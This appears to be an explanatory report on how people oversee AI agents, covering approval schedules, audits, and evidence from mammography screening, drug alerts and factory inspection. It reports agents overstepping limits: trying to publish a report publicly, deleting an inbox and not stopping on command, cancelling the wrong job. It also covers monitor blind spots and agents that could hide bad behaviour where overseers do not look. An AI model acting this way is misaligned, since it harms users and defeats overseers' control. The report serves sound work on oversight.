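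Systems differ in what they ask a person to review after the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes ACE, a research system that asks for one decision on an abstract plan, and Devin, a commercial coding agent that asks about the plan and then about the finished pull request. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, people settled on a plan and could then approve or change the result of each step. After approving a plan in Claude Code, the user can review each edit or leave the rest to auto mode.

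A plan covers only what somebody foresaw. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The plan would have been "upload the report", and a careful person would have approved it. Hossain and colleagues also cite work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Plan approval therefore works best alongside an automatic check that compares each action with the plan.

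### When to check during a long task

A person can check an agent's progress at chosen points between approving its plan and inspecting the final result. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues worked out where those points should be. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the start until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

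Their model turns this into a calculation of expected time. Each step has some chance of being right, and once a step goes wrong, all later ones count as wrong too. If the person checks after step *j*, having last checked after step *i*, the expected time has these parts:

- the time for the check itself
- if everything is right, the expected time for the rest of the task from *j*
- if the first mistake was at step *m*, the time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m*, correct the mistake and redo steps *m* to *j*, plus the expected time for the rest of the task

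The model weights each possible *m* by its probability, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total. In a five-step example, the steps had success chances of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, inspection and repeated step took equally long. Once step 1 was verified, the best times to check were after steps 2, 3 and 5.

A simplified version shows how reliability changes the schedule. If errors are rare and all steps are alike, the best spacing is roughly:

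**steps between checks = √(2 × time per check / (chance of an error per step × time to inspect and redo a step))**

If a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting and redoing a step takes 15 seconds, and 2% of steps contain an error, the person should check about every 8 steps. If errors become 100 times rarer, the interval between checks grows only tenfold, to about 82 steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested their full model with 48 people and a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps and, at the assumed success rates per step, about a one-in-three chance of finishing without an error. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

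Nearly all of the time saved came from early mistakes. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average because people had fewer steps to think about.

The study doesn't show that occasional checks are better than approving every step, since nobody in the main experiment approved every step. Its model counts only time and assumes that a person who checks always notices a mistake, but in the first study people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The largest limitation for safety is that these checks happen after the steps have run. That works for a shopping cart, where the agent can redo its work, but not for a deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions,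 however reliable the agent is.

### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching and interrupting. According to Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

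Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users do not intervene much more often than newcomers. At about four turns per session, a newcomer would interrupt once every five sessions and an experienced user about once every three.

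Not all interruptions are about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. Manual approval was the default at the time, so newcomers may have approved each step only because they hadn't changed the setting. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

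Watching an agent works only if the person knows when to look. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said they could take control of the agent but were still unsure when to check it. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, addresses this by alerting the user when their attention is needed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

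The agent also has to stop when told to. Yan describes an open-source agent that a safety researcher had instructed to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop on command. Interrupting is therefore useful for correcting an agent that is drifting from its task, but it is a poor defence against an action that does immediate damage.

### Why people dispute risk labels

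All these rules except the last need somebody to say which actions are risky, either to write the rule or to test it. The three simulated reviewers in Turan's study, who judged 125 agent actions, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The formula for this measure is:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)**

Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that gave an action the same label, averaged over all actions. Chance agreement depends on how often reviewers use each label. If chance agreement were 40%, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 71% of actions.

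Most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The cautious reviewer and the one who stuck strictly to the rules agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.71) than with the pragmatic reviewer (0.42 and 0.47). Sensible people differ on many of the actions, such as installing a software package or releasing a program to a test system. The choice of reviewer greatly affects workload. Escalating every action the cautious reviewer considered unsafe would send a person 80 of the 125 actions, while using the pragmatic reviewer's judgments would send 38.

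People agree much more about what an action does. In Yan's study, three annotators labelled 120 tools and reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. The comparison with Turan is loose, since Yan's study used people and tools while Turan's used a language model and actions. But it suggests that a company should write its rules in terms of effects, such as "deletes files that existed before the session". The company can then decide once which effects need approval, so reviewers don't have to decide again at every prompt.

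### Auditing what nobody reviewed

Whatever the rule, most actions go ahead without a person seeing them, and the company needs to know how many of those are harmful. It can estimate this by later auditing a random sample of the unreviewed actions. Random audits also make the rule harder to exploit for anyone who can predict which actions it will skip.

Suppose a share *h* of the unreviewed actions is harmful. The chance that *n* randomly drawn actions include no harmful ones is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If an audit finds nothing, the highest believable value of *h* is the one at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. This gives a simple formula, accurate when *n* is large:

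**95% upper bound on the harm rate = 3/*n***

If the company audits 300 unreviewed actions and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of unreviewed actions are harmful. In the running example, if a person reviews 100 actions a day, 900 go unreviewed, so up to 9 of them could still be harmful. The agents take only 10 harmful actions a day, so the audit barely narrows down how many of those go unreviewed.

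The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful action they examine. If they recognise only a share *r*, the bound becomes 3/(*nr*). The table converts this bound into harmful actions a day among the 900.

| Actions audited, none found harmful | Auditor catches all | Auditor catches 80% | Auditor catches 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 11 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

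An auditor with a 17% catch rate, like a fresh tester in Anthropic's study, would have to examine nearly five times as many actions as one with an 80% catch rate to support the same conclusion.

Audits therefore have to be slow and careful. Suppose the company has 50 hours for them. At one minute each, an auditor can examine 3,000 actions, and with a catch rate of 17% these count as 510 perfect audits. At five minutes each, the auditor can examine only 600, but with a catch rate of 90% these count as 540. The slower audit gives a slightly better bound, and its result is much easier to trust, because a hurried auditor may miss some kinds of harm every time, such as damage hidden in a script they never open. Clean audits, however many there are, give no evidence about harm that the auditor can't recognise. No agent is waiting for the answer, so the auditor can open the script, read the whole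 session and see what happened afterwards. The company can measure *r* by planting known harmful actions in the sample.

If an audit does find harm, the best estimate of the rate is the number of harmful actions found divided by *nr*. For example, if 1,000 audits with a catch rate of 80% find two harmful actions, the estimated rate is 0.25%. That is about 2 a day in the running example, though the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 8. Adding this daily estimate to the daily number of harmful actions in the reviewers' queue gives an estimated total, which can be used to calculate the share of all harmful actions that the selection rule sends to a person.

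The arithmetic works only if the sample is representative of the actions the company wants to know about. Audits from before an update to the agent or its automatic check may not apply afterwards. Harmful actions can also cluster within sessions, so 300 actions from 10 sessions provide much less evidence than 300 from separate sessions. When the harm lies in a combination of permitted steps, the auditor has to examine whole sessions, and *n* becomes the number of sessions.

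## What selective review gains besides time

Reviewing fewer items saves time and could also improve safety. Breast screening programmes, hospitals and factories have tried selective review for longer than companies that run AI agents have, and their experience provides evidence about four possible gains.

| Possible gain | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More harm found per item reviewed | A large randomised trial in breast screening | Strong |
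| Warnings taken more seriously | Studies of prescribing alerts, none randomised | Modest, with small effects |
| Better knowledge of what gets through | Statistical reasoning and factory practice | Sound, but only if somebody does the audits |
| Time to find and remove causes | The arguments of quality experts | Weak, because hardly anyone has measured it |

### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to the software-guided system.

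*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the images themselves.

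The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. "Sensitivity" here means the catch rate, not *d′* from signal detection theory.

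| Result | Two readers for every image | Second reader for high-risk images only |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 2.3 times as many cancers per reading (5.5 per 1,000 against 2.4). Much of that increase would have happened under any sensible ranking, because a second look at a healthy image finds nothing. The rise in the total number of cancers found is more impressive. The new system told cancer from healthy tissue slightly better, with catch and false alarm rates that correspond to a *d′* of about 3.0, against 2.8 with standard reading. A greater readiness to say "cancer"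 doesn't explain the rise, because it would have raised false alarms too.

### How much of the gain came from selection

A radiologist still read every image in the trial, so only the second reading was selective. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when nobody looks at the low-risk cases.

The software chose which images got a second reading and also helped radiologists read them. Radiologists in the standard group didn't have that help. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group in which two radiologists read every image with the software's scores and marks.

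An earlier Spanish study of 11,998 women nearly provides that group. Two readers looked at every image with AI support, and on ordinary mammograms they found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.7 among similar women screened earlier. Hernström and colleagues say the increase resembled MASAI's for women of the same age. This suggests that most of MASAI's gain came from the software's help, and that dropping most second readings reduced detection little or not at all. The Spanish comparison wasn't randomised, though, so it can't confirm this.

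The difference is unlikely to be due to less tired radiologists, because the same 16 radiologists read images for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so any tiredness from their overall workload would have affected both groups.

Selection may also have helped radiologists judge the images more accurately. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed them the risk scores, hoping for what they call a "beneficial bias". This uses the low-prevalence effect, since readers should raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The trial didn't test the idea separately, but two studies in Sweden and Hungary that combined AI with a single reader in other ways found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Different software could also explain why those gains were smaller than the trial's.

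The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the scores. The instructions told them to call back women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 38.9% of these women. They knew which group they were reading for, which may have influenced their effort. The trial also took place in one country, with one type of X-ray machine, one AI system and mostly experienced readers.

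### No worse, but not clearly fewer

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that the new system reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The evidence doesn't support so definite a statement. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference, which amounts to 2 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, with a range from 7 fewer to 3 more. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was at most 20% higher, and they succeeded narrowly.

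A clear reduction in interval cancers would have been hard to show. According to ecancer, only an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. Even if the new system had prevented a quarter of them, the difference would have fallen just short of statistical significance in a trial of this size.

The new system found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Without it, most of the other 65 would probably have surfaced at a later screening, or in some cases never. Finding a cancer years early is valuable if it is dangerous, but treating a harmless one does damage. It is reassuring that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive type of pre-invasive cancer didn't increase.

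A company can have the same problem with AI agents. If reviewers stop more risky commands but incidents don't become rarer, some of the extra stops may have prevented nothing. The company should therefore count incidents as well as stopped commands.

### Images that nobody read

The AITIC study in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI by letting software pass some images as normal without any human reader. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, people were to read only the images that scored above 7 out of 10. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* covers the results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Two radiologists with AI support read the images the software had not passed, about a third of the total, and their workload fell by 63.6%.

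| Change per 10,000 women screened | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found | 14 | 10 |
| Extra women called back for tests | 15 | 70 |

AITIC comes closest to true selective review. Its selective system found more cancers in total even though people never saw most of the images. But for each extra cancer, it called back about seven more women, compared with about one more in MASAI. The increases in cancers found and women called back both came from ordinary mammograms, and neither rate changed much with three-dimensional images. As in MASAI, the standard readers had no AI support, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of leaving images unread.

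Cancers in unread images are found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Detection figures alone therefore can't show how many cancers the software passed as normal, and long follow-up matters even more here than in MASAI. The AITIC researchers called for more work on the safety and legal issues of leaving images unread. Further randomised trials of AI in screening are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

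### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. The doctor can accept the alert by dropping one of the drugs, or override it and prescribe both, much as a developer refuses or approves an agent's command. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and reports an average override rate of 79.8%.

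Many overrides are correct. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate for agents. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, and only five of the 44 studies they reviewed measured what happened to patients.

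Sorting alerts by severity appears to make doctors heed them more. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two American hospitals that used the same checking service. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that displayed them differently according to severity and 10% at the one that didn't. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

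The 100% isn't evidence that doctors paid attention, because the first hospital's software used "hard stops" for these alerts, which don't let the doctor go ahead. The result for moderately severe alerts, also 29% against 10%, is more informative. But it still compares two hospitals in the same year, with different doctors and patients, and the displays weren't randomly assigned. The comparison is also about how hospitals present alerts, so it provides little evidence about the effect of showing fewer.

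### What happened when hospitals cut the number of alerts

Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a Boston hospital that gained alerts and then removed some. In 2015 the hospital replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial system, and alerts that interrupted doctors rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of moderately severe alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Acceptance fell even for identical pairs of drugs. For example, doctors accepted 31.7% of alerts about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin before the change, and 17.9% after it.

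In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked for them, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderately severe ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. These figures compare alerts of the same severity, so they are reasonable evidence that people take warnings a little more seriously when there are fewer of them. But the increase reversed only a small part of the earlier drop in acceptance.

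Wright and colleagues think the design of the new system did more damage than the number of alerts. The old software warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug and required a reason for overriding a moderately severe alert. The new software showed all the alerts together when the doctor was ready to sign, and let the doctor dismiss them all with one click. Doctors may also have stopped trusting the alerts by the time the hospital reduced them. A company planning to cut its approval prompts should therefore do it before its staff learn to ignore them, and should also redesign the prompts that remain.

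A hospital in Baltimore made a similar cut in January 2014, dropping drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The acceptance rates in the table are for orders that triggered a single alert.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
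| Orders that triggered an alert | 61,923 | 39,254 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Orders withdrawn after any alert | 3,249 | 2,884 |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that doctors became more attentive. If they had already been accepting severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have raised the rate without any change in behaviour. Doctors didn't pay more attention to the other kinds of alert, though the hospital had hoped they would.

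Meanwhile, doctors withdrew 11% fewer orders, although they placed slightly more overall. In terms of the break-even formula, the reviewers caught a larger share of a smaller set, but fewer in total. Whether patients were worse off depends on how dangerous the orders were that doctors would otherwise have withdrawn, which the study didn't measure.

In Yan's experiment with agent approvals, people who saw fewer prompts did not block a larger share of the bad actions. Knight and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which cutting alerts did not change acceptance. People probably do pay a little more attention to each warning when there are fewer of them, but a company shouldn't expect a large effect from reducing the number alone.

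### Inspecting every item in a factory

Factories faced the question of total review long before hospitals had prescribing software. Joseph Juran, an influential expert on quality control, estimated that inspecting every item finds about 87% of the defects, according to Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*. That is higher than any human catch rate measured at approval prompts, but 13 of every 100 defects would still reach the customer. Juran measured inspectors with a formula:

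**catch rate = (*d* − *k*)/(*d* − *k* + *b*)**

Here *d* is the number of defects the inspector reports, *k* is the number of those that are actually good items, and *b* is the number of defects the inspector misses. If an inspector reports 50 defects, 5 of them wrongly, and misses 5 real ones, the inspector has caught 45 of the 50 real defects, a catch rate of 90%.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose ideas reshaped manufacturing, thought that factories relied far too much on inspection. But Deming's advice on incoming parts wasn't to inspect a few of them as a compromise. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the "all-or-none rule" from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let *p* be the share of defective parts, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. Inspection costs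 *k*₁ per part and saves an average of *p* × *k*₂, so the cheapest policy is:

**inspect everything if *p* > *k*₁/*k*₂, and nothing if *p* < *k*₁/*k*₂**

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit. Repairing a finished set cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so testing all 60 circuits in a set wasted nearly $18. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost $0.25, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One in 1,000 transactions was wrong, twice the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so the store should have checked them all.

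The rule assumes that all items are equally likely to be defective. When a company can rank its items by risk, it can apply the rule to each group separately. In the running example, the good ranking puts 8 harmful actions among the 100 that a person reviews and leaves 2 among the other 900. If each review takes two minutes and reviewers catch everything, reviewing the first group saves work when an average harmful action takes more than 25 minutes to repair. Reviewing the other 900 saves work only when the average repair takes more than 15 hours. At a catch rate of 30%, that threshold rises to 50 hours. Selective review therefore requires the least total work for a wide range of ordinary mistakes, but not for those that take very long to repair.

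Deming's rule also has conditions that agents often fail to meet. It assumes that a test of the finished product will reveal every defective part and that the factory can then replace it. But no final test will reveal every leaked password, and nobody can replace a deleted database that had no backup. The rule also requires a stable share of defects, but an agent's error rate may change with each update.

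Deming also accepted inspecting every item in some other cases. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* gives danger to safety as an example. Deming also advised testing new or changed parts for about six months to collect data. The same practice would suit a newly updated agent, though probably over a shorter period.

### Knowing what gets through

Even when an inspector checks every item, the factory's managers don't know how many defects the inspector missed (*b* in Juran's formula) until someone examines the accepted items again. Likewise, a company that reviews every agent action has to recheck approved actions to learn how many bad ones its reviewers missed.

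In MASAI's standard group, two radiologists read every image, yet 26% of the cancers were found only because the researchers followed the women for two years. Many of those cancers were invisible or absent at screening, so not all of them were reading errors. Without the follow-up, nobody could have calculated the share of cancers that screening caught.

Selective review can free up time for the missing measurement. With the good ranking, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 100 actions finishes in 3 hours 20 minutes, leaving more than half of an eight-hour day for random audits. A company that reviews every action could also audit the ones it approves, but it would need extra staff. The gain is therefore reliable only if the company reserves the saved time for audits.

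Deming saw the same use for inspection. According to the Deming Institute's *Inspection is too late*, inspection can provide useful data on whether a process has gone out of control or an attempted improvement has worked. After the television maker in the example above stopped testing every circuit, it would still have needed to test some to notice if the supplier's quality collapsed.

### Time to remove causes

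Deming's main objection to mass inspection was that it leaves the cause of the defects in place. Approval prompts have one advantage over factory inspection, because they come before the damage. But refusing a bad command does nothing to prevent the agent from proposing another one later.

An agent in Anthropic's incident log was told to "cancel my job" and picked the closest match by name. A reviewer has to notice this mistake each time it happens, but an engineer could change the tool to accept only an exact job number belonging to the user. If this kind of error accounted for 3 of the 10 daily harmful actions in the running example, the change would prevent those 3 every day without anyone's attention, which is as many as an overloaded reviewer stops by examining all 1,000 actions.

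That example is invented, and there is little measured evidence that people use freed time this way. Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time they save on more complex work with patients, but they didn't record how the radiologists in their trial used it.

Industrial history offers some support. In replies to readers of a blog post on Deming's advice, Baudin (2012) says that all the major car and parts companies made this change in the 1980s and that aerospace followed. Companies still inspected, but mainly for a different purpose. This shows that large manufacturers could make the change, but not how much, if at all, it improved quality, since they changed much else in the same years.

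A company can find out whether its reviewers achieve this gain by recording the cause of every harmful action they or the auditors discover. After each fix, it should check whether actions with that cause become rarer in later audits. If the same causes keep returning, the company has saved time but hasn't used it to make its agents safer.

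## When every action should still go to a person

Most of the evidence against total review comes from people who reviewed many mostly harmless items with little time for each. Some work isn't like that. A finance manager who approves a few bank transfers a week can read every one, and money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered. The five main arguments for sending every action to a person vary greatly in strength.

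### Few actions with permanent effects

When there are only a few actions to judge, a reviewer's chance of catching a bad one barely depends on the others. The claim that human review of every action gives the most safety is right in this case because it is based on that assumption.

Low volume also makes it hard to show that review has become unnecessary. The Singapore Consensus, an international report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. By the formula for random audits, 300 payments without an error show only that the error rate is probably no higher than 1%. An agent that makes eight payments a week needs almost nine months to make 300. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 payments, or more than seven years, and the company will have replaced the agent long before then. An agent that runs 1,000 commands a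 day reaches 3,000 in three days, though auditing them takes longer.

Even with a light load, a reviewer may stop expecting errors because they are rare. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the reviewer sees about four wrong ones a year. Planting one wrong payment a week as a test would raise the share of bad payments from 1% to about 12% and take only a few minutes. The argument for having a person review every payment is strong as long as the company tests its reviewer this way.

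### A check that shares the agent's blind spots

Having one frontier model monitor another is typical, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If both learnt from similar data, a misunderstanding that leads the agent to take a harmful action may also lead the monitor to allow it. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in tests, but one in five of the agent's harmful actions in real use comes from a misunderstanding they share. If the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest, it misses 28% in total.

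*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A check may therefore make more errors on this year's agent than it did on last year's. A company should test the check again whenever the agent or the model checking it changes, and keep sandboxes and narrow permissions in place in case the check fails.

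A person won't necessarily catch what the check misses. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. A person who reads the same line of text as the check is unlikely to see more in it. People also have blind spots that others can exploit. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its bad behaviour to those places. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary. A person is a useful second safeguard mainly when they have information that the models lack.

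### Knowledge only the person has

A computational biology lab provides an example of such information. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe how the lab asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer passed the lab's automatic test. The researchers recognised the mistake because they knew how their field does this calculation.

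They found it by examining the agent's work afterwards. Approving each command probably wouldn't have revealed it, since the prompt might have shown only that the agent wanted to run a script. The lab's lead researcher checked another task, classifying leg movements, more efficiently by looking at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If the two lines don't alternate, an earlier step has gone wrong, so one look at the plot can test many actions at once.

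The plot doesn't show every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot can still look plausible.

Private knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve a person, but only at a point where they can use it. A manager who knows that a supplier has disputed an invoice by phone can use that knowledge when asked to approve a payment to the supplier, but not when asked to approve the command `python3 pay.py`, which doesn't name the supplier. Companies can also write some of this knowledge into the agent's instructions, but Passi and Singh point out that spelling out every detail would defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

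### Someone to hold responsible

A recorded approval shows who made a decision. This helps investigators, and a person who expects to answer for a payment may check it more carefully. But if reviewers lack the time or information to judge what they approve, they can end up taking the blame without having real control. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

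Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software misclassified the pedestrian. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver could have watched the road. A reviewer with 29 seconds to judge a command that runs a hidden script would be closer to taking the blame for something they couldn't control.

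American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution when:

**burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss**

This is the same comparison as Deming's rule for inspecting parts. Htin argues that it doesn't work when nobody can carry out the precaution. For example, a doctor can't confirm a tumour that software detected from patterns invisible to the human eye. Htin would instead place duties on companies. A company that uses AI would be negligent if it gave a person an oversight role without designing the system around human abilities. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. These are proposals, not current American law.

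A person can also be responsible for an agent's actions without approving each one. Amazon gives every agent its own identity and logs which employee it acted for, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. That person chose the agent's task and permissions, but may have had little influence over its design.

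### Keeping reviewers in practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As machines take over more of a job, their operators lose the skill and awareness they need when a machine fails. A supporter of total review could argue that approving every action keeps reviewers familiar with normal work, whereas those who see only the strangest 5% of actions may forget what it looks like.

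Mitchell and colleagues doubt that approval provides this kind of practice. They argue that overseeing wears down the skills it requires, because the overseer mostly watches and agrees. They cite reports from programmers who feel distant from the code they must review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence makes the loss of skill plausible, but it doesn't compare people who review every action with people who review only some.

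One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow the plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Both replies are reasonable, but only long-term studies of reviewers could show whether people adapt.

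Their remedies are more useful than the dispute. Reviewers should regularly do the underlying task without AI and take turns between reviewing and other work. They can write down their own recommendation before seeing the agent's, and take a break or retrain if they miss a planted error. Managers can also watch for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

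All these remedies also work with selective review, but they take time, and one person with 1,000 actions to approve has no time left to practise the job. So the need for skill is a better reason to schedule practice than to review every action, for which it is a weak reason.

### Where researchers and companies stand

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents more than the people who oversee them. They want developers to give overseers' needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a whole. Before a risky step, it could ask the reviewer what assumption the approval depends on. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success during training, careless approvals will reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

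Passi and Singh call for "selective transparency", which means showing people the information they need to notice a failure, at a level of detail that suits the task and the user. In one study they mention, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking that one answer would take about half an hour of reading. The report also recommends that employers give overseers dedicated time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups.

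Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people who must approve actions repeatedly do it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. He compares them with nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. The Next Web reports no measurements to support this view, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer interruptions. But the decline he describes resembles the one in Anthropic's study.

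Amazon's outages offer limited support for more human review. Its retail website failed several times in one week in March 2026, once for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information. If so, a person was already involved, and a second approval would have helped only if the second person had known the information was wrong. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues.

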